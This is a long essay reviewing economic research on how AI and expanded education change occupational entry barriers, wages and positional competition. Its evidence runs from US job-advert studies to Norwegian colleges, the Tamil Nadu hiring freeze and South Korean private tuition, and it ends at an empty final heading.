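AI can make existing experts faster, but it can also change who is able to do the job. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) summarises a framework for this second effect from their 2025 paper, *Expertise*. In this framework, an occupation is a bundle of tasks that one worker has to do, some of which need more training than others. Automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes.

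A hypothetical occupation has three equally important tasks that require one, four and twelve months of training, an average of 5.7 months. If software takes over the one-month task, the average for the remaining tasks rises to eight months. Fewer people qualify, and those who do can expect higher pay. If software takes over the twelve-month task instead, the average falls to 2.5 months. More people can do the work, so employment can grow while pay falls. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson found both patterns in four decades of American data.

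The result for easy tasks depends on how one defines the barrier to entry. If a worker must be able to do every task in the bundle, the hardest one sets the barrier. Removing the one-month task then leaves the barrier at twelve months, although it frees some of the worker's time. Removing the twelve-month task lowers the barrier to four months, so automating the hardest work lets more people in under either definition.

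The framework is a reason for caution about AI exposure scores, which treat all of an occupation's automatable tasks alike. One question in lecture slides from MIT (2026) is whether "good exposure" exists. In standard models it mostly does not, because automation moves work from people to machines and raises wages only as a side effect. In Autor and Thompson's framework, a highly exposed occupation may become better paid, though it may also employ fewer people, so a trainee who takes rising pay as a sign of plentiful jobs could be badly wrong.

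In one of Autor and Thompson's scenarios, society fails to imagine what expertise will be needed, and the main problem is managing the move from old work to new. They also point out that AI could open up exclusive occupations by helping more people, with suitable training, do valuable work in fields such as health care, law and the skilled trades. Training would be useful in that case because AI would have made the work easy enough to learn in a course. But as more people became able to do the work, the scarcity that made those jobs well paid would erode.

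### A race between productivity and scarcity

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) estimates both effects across 923 American occupations. Its wage equation is the formula above, except that the number of workers in an occupation depends on who qualifies and which of the jobs open to them they choose. AI raises pay by making workers more productive and lowers it by letting more people enter the occupation.

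To measure the barriers to entering occupations, Hosseini and Lichtinger had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks requires on a scale of one to five. They converted the ratings into months of training and averaged them for each occupation. The model then rated the tasks again, assuming workers had a capable AI assistant. The share of tasks in the second-highest category fell from 30 percent to 8.4 percent, and the share in the lowest rose from 6 percent to 22.9 percent. They also removed about a fifth of the tasks because AI could do at least 80 percent of each one. Together, these changes would allow another 11 percent of the whole workforce to qualify for the average occupation.

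The productivity measure is an estimate of how much working time AI could save. It averaged 17 percent and was higher in occupations that need more expertise.

University teaching assistants and aerospace engineers show how much the two measures can differ from exposure scores. AI could automate a similar share of both jobs. For teaching assistants, that share includes relatively expert work such as grading, and nearly 30 percent of the workforce would newly qualify for the job. For aerospace engineers, it is mostly documentation and record keeping, so the remaining work is harder on average. Few people are close to qualified for that job anyway, and the pool of eligible workers hardly grows.

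Barriers to entry fall considerably in many skilled occupations, but in roughly the top tenth by expertise, few people are just below the threshold and able to take advantage. Those occupations get the largest productivity gains and face very little new competition.

In the model, AI raises pay inequality between occupations because higher productivity widens the gap more than lower barriers narrow it. Before AI, the occupation at the 90th percentile of pay earns about 3.2 times as much as the one at the 10th. Lower barriers alone would reduce this ratio to 2.9, and higher productivity alone would raise it to 3.9. Together, they raise it to about 3.5.

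Hosseini and Lichtinger then built a second version of the model in which retraining takes time and depends on where a person starts, so that a nurse can retrain more easily as a doctor than as a lawyer. A language model estimated that AI would cut the average retraining time between occupations from 1.15 years to 0.89. With productivity held constant, these lower barriers reduce wage inequality between occupations by about 9 percent, measured by the variance of log wages. Half of the change happens within five years and 80 percent within nine.

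In this version, people leave low-paid work for expert work in large numbers. The number of lawyers and related workers eventually more than doubles, and their pay falls by 17 percent. Pay rises by a few percent in jobs such as retail and food service because fewer people are left to do them. When pay can adjust in this way, people who do not train benefit from other people's training. In Thurow's queue model they are worse off, since the clerks in that example lost their jobs to new graduates.

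These are estimates of what could happen, and they rely heavily on a language model's ratings of what language models can do. The ratings are consistent with other evidence. Occupations rated as more expert require more education and pay more, and people tend to give Anthropic's Claude the tasks rated as automatable. But nobody can yet check how much training a job will need once everyone has a good assistant, and Hosseini and Lichtinger advise caution about those estimates.

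The main version also leaves out employers who use AI in place of workers. When Hosseini and Lichtinger added this substitution, the effect on inequality ranged from a strong increase to a decrease, depending on numbers that are hard to measure. The omission is serious for the argument about training, which starts from the premise that employers need fewer experts.

### A more optimistic model

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) includes automation and reaches a more favorable result. Althoff and Reichardt estimated their model using a survey that has followed the careers of a group of Americans since 1979. In the model, workers have manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills. They do worse at tasks that demand more skill than they have, but they learn by attempting them.

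AI can make everyone faster at a task, take the task over, or simplify it so that it needs less skill. In the scenario with moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 percent. Nearly all the wage growth comes from faster work and automation. Inequality falls because simplification lets less skilled people do jobs they previously could not. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

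The elasticity helps to explain why these results differ from Hosseini and Lichtinger's. Althoff and Reichardt use 1.57, which lies between two published estimates, while Hosseini and Lichtinger use 5. In the formula, a 1 percent rise in productivity offsets the effect on pay of an (s − 1) percent rise in the number of workers, which is 4 percent at an elasticity of 5 but only 0.57 percent at 1.57. With a higher elasticity, pay therefore depends more on productivity and less on how scarce workers are. If the number of lawyers more than doubled, as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's long-run estimate, an elasticity of 1.57 would imply a fall in pay of about 42 percent instead of 17, though fewer people would presumably become lawyers if pay fell that much.

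Productivity gains favour highly paid occupations in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model but have little effect on inequality in Althoff and Reichardt's. Anyone planning a training programme with either model would need the elasticity for the occupation concerned, and a single figure for the whole economy is a poor guide to an occupation's elasticity.

Althoff and Reichardt compare their predictions with what happened to radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton urged people to stop training them. Between 2016 and 2024, radiologists' employment grew by 23.2 percent, compared with an average of 9.8 percent across occupations, while their pay grew by 30.1 percent, compared with an average of 36.9 percent. One would expect more jobs and slower pay growth if simplification had let more people into the occupation. But demand for scans could have risen for other reasons, so the comparison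 is weak evidence that AI was the cause. It does show that employment in an expert occupation can grow quickly while AI spreads through it. For telemarketers, by contrast, AI could automate all twelve of their tasks, and the model predicts a sharp fall in jobs for their occupational group.

Even in this optimistic model, the case for training is mixed. AI lowers the return to skill, most of all to verbal skill, and people respond by learning less. They also learn less from simplified work, which slightly reduces average wages. A government that wants to spread the gains might do better by helping people use AI than by sending them on long courses. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that adopting AI costs about a quarter of a worker's output, and somewhat more for people who learn slowly. With these costs included, the ratio of high to low wages still falls by 15 percent, but the average wage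 gain shrinks from 28 percent to 0.3 percent.

The model has no unemployment. Workers move to new occupations at a cost, but they never wait for a vacancy, and the same is true in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model. Both models show what happens if pay falls far enough for everyone to be employed, so neither can test whether training leaves qualified people queuing for jobs.

### Interchangeable workers

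Pay can also fall when the number of workers and the demand for their output stay the same. *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) studies one way this can happen. The basic economics is similar to that of competition between brands.

A hypothetical freelance translator could earn $40 an hour doing other work. Her clients like her style, and raising her fee by 1 percent would lose her 3 percent of her business. Under the standard pricing formula for a seller in this position, her most profitable fee is $60 an hour. AI then makes most translators' work look much the same. If a 1 percent increase now loses her 11 percent of her business, her most profitable fee falls to $44. Clients have less reason to choose her over someone else, even though her work is no worse and they may want as much translation as ever.

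This elasticity concerns how readily customers switch between workers, whereas s concerns how much of the occupation's work they buy in total. The two can change independently. For example, cheaper translation might create many new jobs even as each translator loses the power to charge more than other translators.

Commoditization reduces the value of ranking first, but a worker may still gain from a course that makes them stand out. This gain is partly positional because it lasts only until others take the same course.

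### When falling pay discourages training

In the example with 100 posts, up to 500 people would train because the pay for a post never fell. James Heckman, Lance Lochner and Christopher Taber examined the opposite case in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998). They simulated a $500 increase in US college tuition subsidies, funded by higher taxes.

When they held wages constant, college attendance rose by 5.3 percent. When they let wages adjust, it rose by only 0.46 percent. A larger supply of graduates lowers graduates' pay relative to everyone else's. Students in the model anticipate this, so most of those whom the subsidy would have attracted decide not to go.

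The result is discouraging for a government that wants to retrain millions of people. A small trial hardly changes wages, so the response to it can greatly overstate the response to a national programme. But falling pay also prevents much of the waste in the queue models. This depends on students knowing what graduates will earn years later. If they go by today's salaries instead, too many may train before pay falls.

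There is good evidence that wages respond to the supply of educated workers over long periods. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, finds that supply and demand account for most of the changes in American pay gaps from the 19th century to about 2015. After 1980, computers increased the demand for graduates while growth in their supply slowed, and the college wage premium rose. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reports that the premium fell by about 8 percent between 2022 and 2026.

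Young people can also respond to AI by choosing a different first job. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, models this using career histories from LinkedIn. As people change which jobs they start in, automation's effect on relative wages softens over time, and its gains spread more evenly across workers with different skills. But automating one occupation can also lead to more automation higher on the same career ladder. One plausible reason is that fewer people then get the experience they need for senior jobs, which makes senior workers scarcer and gives employers more reason to automate their work.

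## What happened when more people gained education

*Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020) compared adverts that the same American employer posted for the same job title in the same state in 2007 and 2010. The share asking for at least a bachelor's degree rose from 21 to 31 percent. The average state's unemployment rate roughly doubled over those years, so employers had many more applicants to choose from.

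Employers may have raised their education requirements because more applicants could meet them, which would be credential inflation. If the work stayed the same, a degree mostly helped its holder get ahead of other applicants. But some firms were also buying new equipment and software, which may have made some jobs harder even though their titles didn't change. In those jobs, a degree may also have increased output.

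### Returning soldiers

Modestino, Shoag and Ballance used 36.2 million online job adverts from 2007, 2010 and 2012. They first compared states within the same detailed occupation. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a rise of 0.64 percentage points in the share of adverts asking for a degree, and 0.84 points in the share asking for four or more years of experience. A deep recession also changes which firms are hiring, so they then compared adverts for the same job title at the same employer in the same state. The effect was still about half a point for both requirements.

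But a job can change while its title stays the same, so they also needed a rise in applicants that was unrelated to employers' plans. The withdrawal of US troops from Iraq and Afghanistan provided one, adding 200,000 to 300,000 veterans a year to the American labour force between 2010 and 2012. Veterans tend to go into particular occupations, such as security guard, aircraft mechanic and computer support specialist, and many return to the state where they were born. Some occupations in some states therefore gained far more applicants than others. The study assigned veterans to their states of birth, rather than the states where they lived, because they might have moved to places with better jobs.

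Where the increase in veterans was larger by one standard deviation, the shares of adverts asking for a degree and for four years of experience each rose by about 1.6 percentage points more. The result was similar within the same job title at the same employer. The end of a war hardly changes an aircraft mechanic's work, so this is good evidence that employers ask for more education and experience even when the work stays the same. Veterans were about as likely as other Americans to have a degree, so the study shows how employers respond to more job seekers but doesn't test how they respond to better-educated ones.

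By the study's estimate, growth in the number of job seekers accounts for only 18 percent of the rise in degree requirements between 2007 and 2010, and 25 percent of the rise in experience requirements. The simpler comparison between states puts these shares at up to 30 percent and nearly 50 percent. Adverts also record only what employers asked for, and some employers presumably settled for less.

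### When the job itself changed

*Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2018) compared American metropolitan areas that the recession hit hard with areas it hit less hard. Requirements rose more in the hard-hit areas, and the difference lasted at least until the end of 2015. This suggests that employers were not only taking advantage of a glut of applicants, since they should then have relaxed their requirements as the glut cleared.

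Two other findings suggest that the work had changed. Requirements rose along with capital investment, both across metropolitan areas and across firms. They also rose most in routine office work, where pay grew relative to other occupations. An employer who was only being choosier would not need to buy equipment or pay more. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that firms used the recession to reorganise production around new technology. The correlation doesn't show which came first, though. A firm that found graduates easy to hire might then have bought software that only they could use well.

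In *No Longer Qualified?*, Modestino, Burke and colleagues (2023) tracked about 200 million job adverts from 2007 to 2019 and found that changes in degree requirements differed greatly between occupations. They divided the labour market into 94 occupational groups. During the recession, the share of adverts asking for a degree rose by less than the economy-wide average of 10.8 percentage points in 61 groups and by more in the other 33. The study calls the increase temporary in 18 of those 33 groups, where employers later reversed more than a tenth of it. In the remaining 15, employers kept almost all of the increase. For example, lawyers and judges were in a group with a lasting increase, while legal support workers were in a group with a temporary one.

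The main difference between the temporary and lasting groups was demand for software skills. Employers in both asked for more of these skills during the recession. In the recovery, employers in the temporary groups dropped more than half of the new software requirements, while those in the lasting groups kept adding more. The increase extended beyond engineers and programmers. For example, the share of adverts for marketing and sales managers that mentioned customer-management software rose by nearly eight percentage points. Median pay also rose more in the lasting groups, mainly because of gains among better-paid workers.

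How quickly people without degrees found work depended heavily on their kind of occupation. By 2016 they were finding work faster than graduates in the temporary groups, but in the lasting groups they remained slower throughout the recovery.

The label "temporary" can understate how much of the increase in requirements lasted. An occupation counts as temporary if employers reversed 11 percent of its increase, even though nearly nine tenths remained. Across all occupations, employers had reversed only about 10 percent of the increase by 2019. So some credential inflation could have lasted for years without appearing as a separate category in these results.

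The use of new software does not prove that the work needed a degree, either. Employers in the lasting groups asked for more than 200 different software skills per occupation, on average, and nobody could learn them all. *No Longer Qualified?* suggests that employers treated a degree as evidence that an applicant could learn whichever programs the firm used. This is close to Thurow's job queue, in which employers rank applicants by how much they would cost to train. The work had changed, but a few months learning the right software might have prepared someone for it as well as four years at university.

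### New colleges in Norway

Opening a college is a closer parallel to a training programme than a recession is, because a college adds educated workers year after year, while a recession adds job seekers without adding much education. Norway's parliament voted in 1968 to create regional colleges, mainly because the universities were full. Between 1967 and 1981, 15 of the country's nearly 400 municipalities gained a college, counting three colleges outside that reform. The colleges taught two- or three-year courses and did almost no research. Eight years after a college opened, its full-time enrolment was on average about a quarter of the number of graduate workers in its area in 1970.

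Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes (2018), in *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change*, compared each of these municipalities with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other municipalities in the same part of Norway. They chose the weights so that the control's education levels and pay followed the same path as the municipality's before its college opened. Ten years after an opening, graduates' share of workers under 35 was nearly four percentage points higher than in the control.

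Graduates' pay rose relative to other workers' pay. It should have fallen if the number of graduate jobs had been fixed, or if the extra supply of graduates had only pushed down pay. Older graduates gained soon after the college opened. Young graduates had to compete with the extra graduates, and at first their pay relative to non-graduates was about the same as in the control areas. Later it was higher than in the control areas.

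The study favours an explanation from a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which a larger supply of skilled people can increase the demand for them. In a hypothetical town, a factory could install a design system that costs $300,000 a year and enables each graduate to produce an extra $20,000. With ten graduates the system would lose money, so the factory doesn't install it. Above 15 graduates it would be profitable. As the number rises from ten to 15, graduates' pay falls because more of them are doing the old kind of work. Then the factory installs the system, each graduate becomes more productive, and their pay can rise above where it started.

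Evidence from factories supports this account. Using plants' output records rather than wage data, Carneiro and colleagues found that graduates became more productive after a college opened. Firms also spent more on research and development. Graduates' relative pay rose around the nine colleges that taught science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The other six had no clear effect on relative pay, although they also produced graduates and presumably brought students and salaries into town. This makes it unlikely that the gains came from colleges' local spending, and suggests that what people study matters more than how many of them study.

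The study is less informative about how quickly firms responded. To separate the effect of supply from the effect of new technology, it assumes that firms did not change their methods for the first two years. Assuming three or four years gives similar results. With the two-year assumption, a 1 percent rise in the ratio of graduates to other workers lowers graduates' relative pay by about 0.9 percent if technology stays the same. New technology then raises it by an extra 1.5 percent a year. Someone who trains at the beginning may therefore wait several years for demand to catch up.

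A local comparison of this kind can also overstate the gain to the country. If a firm expanded in a college town instead of a nearby town, the college town gained growth that the other town lost, and the other town may have been in the control group. The rise in productivity suggests that this displacement does not account for the whole gain, but the comparison cannot show how much of the gain was new.

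### Britain's extra graduates

Britain expanded education much more. In 1993, 11 percent of the population had a degree. That share had doubled by 2006 and tripled by 2016. Blundell, Green and Jin (2021) show in *The UK as a Technological Follower* that the ratio of the median graduate's hourly pay to that of someone with school qualifications hardly moved over the same period. They tested whether changes in the workforce, such as immigration, more women in work or a shift in graduates' ability, might be hiding a fall, and found that none of them explained the flat trend.

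Blundell and colleagues think it more likely that firms adapted to the growing supply of graduates than that new technology happened to raise demand at exactly the same rate. In their model, a firm can either centralise decisions among managers and give other workers narrow tasks, or let people throughout the organisation make decisions. Decentralising this way takes more educated workers. American firms had already developed decentralised methods, so British firms could copy them once they had enough graduates.

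A simplified example shows why pay can stay flat. A town has 100 workers in 20 teams of five. A centralised team has one graduate and four others and produces $200,000 a year. A decentralised team has three graduates and two others and produces $240,000. Firms compete for workers until each team's pay equals what it produces.

| Graduates among the 100 workers | Centralised teams | Decentralised teams | Graduate's pay | Other worker's pay | Total output |
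|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 5 | $56,000 | $36,000 | $4.2 million |
| 50 | 5 | 15 | $56,000 | $36,000 | $4.6 million |
| 70 | 0 | 20 | $48,000 | $48,000 | $4.8 million |

As long as both kinds of team exist, only one pair of wages lets both break even, so wages cannot change. When 20 more people get degrees, ten teams reorganise and nobody's pay falls. Each new graduate earns $20,000 more and adds $20,000 to output, so the private return equals the social return, unlike in the queue for fixed posts.

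But the process reaches its limit at 60 graduates, when every team has become decentralised. The next ten graduates have to do work that needs no degree, so their education adds nothing to output, and the graduate premium disappears. An expansion can therefore be fully productive for years and then become wasteful, and nobody can tell from the flat premium that the limit is near.

Blundell and colleagues built their model to produce a flat premium, so, as they acknowledge, the flat premium is not evidence for it. Their better evidence comes from a survey of British workplaces. Workers gained more control over how they did their jobs in the areas where the share of graduates rose most. To check that graduates were the cause, they predicted the rise in each area's graduate share partly from the number of young people living there in 1995, before most of them had started work. Birth rates in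 the 1970s seem unlikely to have depended on how firms would organise themselves twenty years later. Less-educated workers also gained more control than graduates did, as one would expect if graduates already made most of their own decisions.

This evidence matters because the job queue could also produce a steady premium. Suppose the analysts, clerks and casual workers in the earlier example earn $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000. While only the analysts have degrees, graduates earn $60,000 on average and everyone else earns $30,000, a ratio of 2. After the casual workers get degrees and displace the clerks, graduates average $50,000 and the others $20,000, a ratio of 2.5. The premium has risen although the town has the same jobs as before. A government that judges an expansion by the graduate premium could therefore count it as a success when it only changed who holds which job.

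An average can also hide people who gained little. *The college wage premium and the expansion of higher education* (Walker and Zhu, 2008) found no significant overall fall in the premium for young British men or women who graduated, using data from 1994 to 2006. It did fall for men in the bottom quarter of unobserved skill, meaning those who earned least among people with similar recorded characteristics. An expansion may well draw in more people like them, and their experience may be a better guide than the average for someone deciding whether to enrol.

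### Years of schooling or place in the queue

Sociologists have tested the positional view more directly by asking whether years of education or rank in the education distribution better predicts how a person does at work. *Has Education Become More Positional?* (Thijs Bol, 2015) does this for the years 1985 to 2007. A degree puts someone in the top 10 percent of a generation if 10 percent have one, but it guarantees only a place in the top 40 percent if 40 percent do. Graduates from these two generations should do about equally well if skill is what counts, but those from the first should do better if rank is what counts.

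Years of education and educational rank are hard to separate, because within one generation in one country, a person with more years also ranks higher. Researchers therefore have to compare generations or countries, which differ in many other ways.

In *Relative Education and the Advantage of a College Degree* (2018), Jonathan Horowitz used data from 1971 to 2010 to compare generations of Americans born over about 70 years. He scored occupations by the verbal, quantitative and analytic skill they require. As degrees became more common, a degree did less to help a person get work that required these skills, and graduates were more likely to end up in jobs that made little use of their education.

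This result fits the job queue better than the British evidence does, but both findings could hold if the number of demanding jobs grew more slowly than the number of graduates. We also can't infer much from it about whether the education was useful, because a skill can add as much to output as before and still become less of an advantage when more people have it. But it is evidence against the hope that expert jobs will appear as fast as people qualify for them.

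### What is similar about AI

Employers raised their hiring requirements when the number of applicants rose quickly and employers had no new use for the extra applicants. AI could create the same conditions in an occupation that now needs fewer people to do the work. Experienced workers who lose their jobs would compete with new trainees, and a retraining programme could add thousands more applicants within two years. The comparable increase took a decade in Norway and two decades in Britain.

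Better tests would not solve this, because employers can still raise the pass mark when capable applicants outnumber jobs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI could replace the degree as evidence of competence by assessing samples of applicants' work. Such tests might spare people the cost of a degree they do not need.

The expansion of education raised demand for skilled people when firms could adopt a method that made better use of them and needed more of them. Some uses of AI may work this way. A clinic might use it to offer treatments that were once too complicated, and then need more trained staff to deliver them. But AI can also reduce the number of skilled people a firm needs. If it let a decentralised team in the example produce the same output with one graduate instead of three, teams that adopted it would let graduates go instead of taking more on, and training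 more people would give firms no reason to create graduate posts.

The order of events also differs. In Norway and Britain the graduates came first, and firms then changed their methods to use them. With AI the technology is arriving first, as it did in the American occupations where software requirements kept rising after 2010. Employers in those occupations rewarded people who had the skills they wanted, so training can pay even when the technology comes first. However, employers wanted skills that suited the new software, and people who choose a course before employers have settled on how to use AI have to guess what those skills will be.

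## Examinations with a fixed number of places

A government that hires by examination sets both the number of posts and the pay, so the contest for those posts is close to pure positional competition. Such contests are common. *Hiring from a pool of workers* (2020) notes that Brazil's constitution requires open competition for public jobs at every level of government, and that France fills most of its public posts through annual contests.

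In India, government jobs are valuable enough that people spend years pursuing them. Mangal (2024), in *How Much Are Government Jobs in Developing Countries Worth?*, studied 147 people preparing for civil service examinations in the city of Pune and inferred how much they valued a government job from how they searched for one. Benefits other than pay made up at least two thirds of that value. According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, one to two million people apply for government jobs in the state of Tamil Nadu each year and far fewer than 1 percent get one.

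### The Tamil Nadu hiring freeze

In November 2001 a budget crisis led Tamil Nadu to stop most hiring for posts it considered non-essential. Doctors, teachers and police were exempt, so the freeze fell mainly on general administrative jobs such as junior assistant. In *The Long-Run Costs of Highly Competitive Exams for Government Jobs*, Mangal (2022) found that advertised vacancies in the affected posts fell 86 percent, from 2,109 a year to 302. Normal hiring resumed in July 2006, a few months after the government lost an election.

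Candidates in Tamil Nadu kept applying even though there were fewer places. For posts that the state advertised both before and during the freeze, vacancies fell by about 75 percent and applications rose by about 7 percent, so each vacancy drew more than four times as many applicants. In the 100-post example, by contrast, cutting the posts by 86 percent would reduce the number of people for whom training is worthwhile from 500 to 70.

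Mangal suggests two reasons why candidates kept studying during the hiring freeze. Nobody knew how long it would last, and anyone who stopped studying risked being out of practice when hiring resumed. Examinations also became rarer, so overconfident candidates had fewer chances to discover that they were unlikely to pass.

To measure the effect on employment, Mangal compared male graduates in Tamil Nadu who were due to finish college during the freeze with earlier graduates at the same ages. He then compared this difference with the same difference in other Indian states, which as far as he could tell had no freeze. This removes the effect of changes that affected young graduates throughout India. Before the freeze, 73 percent of these men in Tamil Nadu had jobs. The freeze lowered that share by 9.5 percentage points. About half of those who would otherwise have had jobs were unemployed,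 and most of the rest had enrolled in further study, which often gives candidates a place to prepare for the next examination.

The main risk in this comparison is that something else went wrong in Tamil Nadu at the same time. To check, Mangal looked at men with less than ten years of schooling, who could not sit the examinations, and found no change in their employment. Wages in the state also rose by about 8 percent relative to other states, which is evidence against a local slump. Graduates were only about a tenth of men in this age group, though, so their absence from the workforce can hardly explain the whole rise. When Mangal used only neighbouring states for comparison, the estimated fall in employment was 7 points, and the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect.

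The withheld posts would have employed at most 0.6 percent of these men. On the main estimate, roughly 16 men were out of work for every post the state withheld. The smallest effect within the margin of error, 2.4 points, implies four men per post. These figures cover only the competition that the freeze added, and many people were already studying full time before it began.

### Ten years later

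Mangal used a different survey, from 2014 to 2019, to study the men who had graduated during the freeze and were by then in their thirties. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to be married than the comparison suggests they would have been, and 9 points more likely to live with parents or grandparents. They were also 2.2 points more likely to have no occupation, a large increase given that only 1.4 percent of men in the sample had none. Older relatives seem to have made up some of the lost income by retiring later.

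The evidence on earnings is weaker. Mangal found no fall in individual income, but the estimate is very imprecise. The men's households spent about 11 percent less per earning member, which is indirect evidence of lower earning capacity, but the margin of error includes zero. The men were also 5 percentage points less likely to hold a government job, about ten times the effect that the lost vacancies can explain. Their examination skills may have faded during the freeze, but the survey may also include too many of the people whom the freeze hurt most. If it does, the estimates of the other long-run effects are too large as well.

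Economists disagree about how much the studying is worth. Marginal Revolution's *The Tragedy of India’s Government-Job Prep Towns* (2025) argues that the examinations sort people but don't build skills they can use elsewhere. Mangal's results are consistent with this, since useful preparation should eventually have raised unsuccessful candidates' earnings in other work. But years without a job can damage a person's career even if they learned something during that time. *Implications of Public Sector Hiring Structures on Private Sector Labor Markets*, a registered experiment in which recruiters at an Indian staffing firm evaluate CVs, should provide more direct evidence of how private employers regard long preparation. Harder competition might also give the state better officials, a benefit Mangal did not measure.

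### Private tuition in South Korea

South Korean families compete for places at a few elite universities and spend heavily on private tuition, much of it at academies called hagwons. Total spending fell by 5.7 percent in 2025, to 27.5 trillion won, because there were fewer pupils and a smaller share of them had tuition. But spending per tutored pupil reached a record 604,000 won a month (김, 2026, *사교육비 1조7000억 줄었다는데…우리 집만 늘었나?*). In Seoul, the families of about a quarter of all pupils spent at least a million won a month.

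In a survey covered by 이데일리's *서울 학부모 10명 중 8명은 “사교육비 부담”* (2026), more than eight in ten Seoul parents who paid for private tutoring found the cost stressful, but fewer than 5 percent planned to spend less. This is consistent with each family fearing that it will fall behind the others, though parents who simply value the lessons might answer the same way.

Better evidence comes from *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2023), which uses the curfews that Korean provinces place on hagwons. Some provinces moved theirs from midnight to 10 or 11 p.m. between 2011 and 2013. A 10 p.m. curfew lowered tuition spending among the richest 15 percent of families by roughly 9 to 14 percent. Poorer families' children seldom attended so late, so the curfew should hardly have affected them directly. Yet when rich families' tuition spending fell by 10 percent,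 tuition's share of poorer families' budgets fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 6 percent, apparently because they had less to keep up with. Once the calculation allows for changes common to all provinces in each year, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

### A model of keeping up

Kim and colleagues built these comparisons into a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on educating each one. Parents value their own consumption and leisure, and they also get satisfaction from their children equal to

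φ(n) log(h − χH)

where n is the number of children, h is each child's human capital (the skill that determines later earnings), and H is the average human capital of the top 15 percent of children. The function φ(n) rises with the number of children. The number χ measures how much parents care about the comparison, and if it is zero they care only about their own child's level.

Suppose H is 6 and χ is 0.078, the value Kim and colleagues estimated. Parents then subtract about 0.47 from their child's human capital before valuing it. This comparison makes a small improvement worth 10 percent more to the parents of a child at 5, and 88 percent more to the parents of a child at 1. Concern about status therefore puts more pressure on families whose children are behind, and these families are more often poor. Each child also becomes more expensive, so parents have fewer children.

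Kim and colleagues chose values for 11 parameters to match 12 features of Korean data, including family size, income inequality, working hours and education spending. Most of the data covered families of women born between 1970 and 1975. The curfew evidence and the share of the poorest fifth of couples who had no children had the most influence on the value of χ. The fitted model gives an average of 1.92 children per woman, compared with 1.91 in the data, but somewhat overstates education spending.

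When they then set χ to zero, births rose by 28 percent, to 2.45 per woman. Education spending per child fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent of income in the poorest fifth of families, and from 10.2 to 6.3 percent in the richest fifth. On these figures, comparison with other children accounts for nearly two thirds of poor families' spending and more than a third of rich families'.

The estimated rise in births has changed between versions of the paper. Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2022) put it at 15 percent in an earlier version, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

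### Taxing tuition

A tax on tuition makes every family buy less of it. This lowers H, so other families feel less need to spend. Output in the model also falls, because Kim and colleagues assume that tuition produces real skill. If tuition taught only exam technique, cutting it would not reduce the output of later generations.

In the first version, children don't compete for places. Kim and colleagues also tried a version in which parents want their children to get into college and a child's chances fall as other children improve. This second version is closer to an examination with a fixed number of places, and the tax works differently in it.

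| Long-run effect of a 20% tuition tax | Parents compare children's education | Parents want a college place |
|---|---|---|
| Education spending per child | Falls from 11.0% to 7.4% of income | Falls from 9.6% to 7.9% of income |
| Children per woman | Rises from 1.92 to 2.01 | Falls from 1.90 to 1.88 |
| Output per person | Falls 10% | Falls 9% |

When college places are limited, the tax still reduces competition between families, but it also makes the tuition they continue to buy more expensive. These two effects on the cost of a child roughly cancel out, so a tax can cut spending on competition for fixed places without making families feel they can afford more children.

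In the first version, the best policy for the current generation of parents is a 22 percent tax with a child allowance of about $61 a month. It cuts education spending by 39 percent and raises births by 11 percent, but leaves later generations with less skill and lower output. In September 2026 the researchers proposed a narrower tax. It would apply to high-income households, whose spending other families try to match, and would fund childbirth incentives, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's birthrate could have been 28% higher without private education competition* (2026).

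### Bans and curfews

Kim and colleagues did not simulate a cap on study hours. By the logic of their model, a cap that reduced tuition among top families would also lower H and ease the pressure on everyone else. Unlike a tax, it would raise no money, and families could avoid it by buying a kind of tuition it did not cover.

South Korea has tried to limit private tuition for decades. *Regulating private tutoring consumption in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2016) describes how the government abolished entrance examinations for middle schools in 1969 and later assigned pupils to high schools by lottery in the main cities. Spending on tuition did not fall. In 1980 the government banned private tuition altogether, and parents turned to illegal tutors, who charged extra for the risk. The government gradually relaxed the ban, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rest in 2000.

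Choi and Choi then used survey data on about 190,000 pupils between 2009 and 2012 to compare regions that tightened their curfews with regions that did not. They found no significant fall in hours of tuition or spending on it. High school pupils bought more of other kinds of tuition, which tend to cost more than hagwon classes. Cho and Choi also found no reduction in spending or total hours, although pupils slept longer and spent more time on the internet for fun.

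These results are hard to reconcile with the fall in spending that Kim and colleagues found. Age may explain part of the difference, since Kim and colleagues studied middle school pupils, while Choi and Choi regard their high school results as the more reliable. An average could also hide a fall among rich families. But Cho and Choi found no change in how pupils from the highest-status families used their time, which fits poorly with the idea that curfews mainly restrained the rich. The value of χ, and therefore the 28 percent figure, depends partly on that idea.

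Families can also spend more without adding hours, which a curfew does not prevent. 이데일리's *경쟁 뒤처질까 불안한 부모들…천정부지 사교육비 낳았다* (2026) reports a state research institute's finding that parents under competitive pressure tend to buy more expensive tuition, not more of it. Sand's *Preschool test ban forces South Korea’s English hagwons to rethink placement* (2026) describes the newest restriction, a ban on academies giving young children entrance and placement tests. The ban may spare young children a test, but it adds no places at the universities their parents want them to attend.

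### How far the comparison goes

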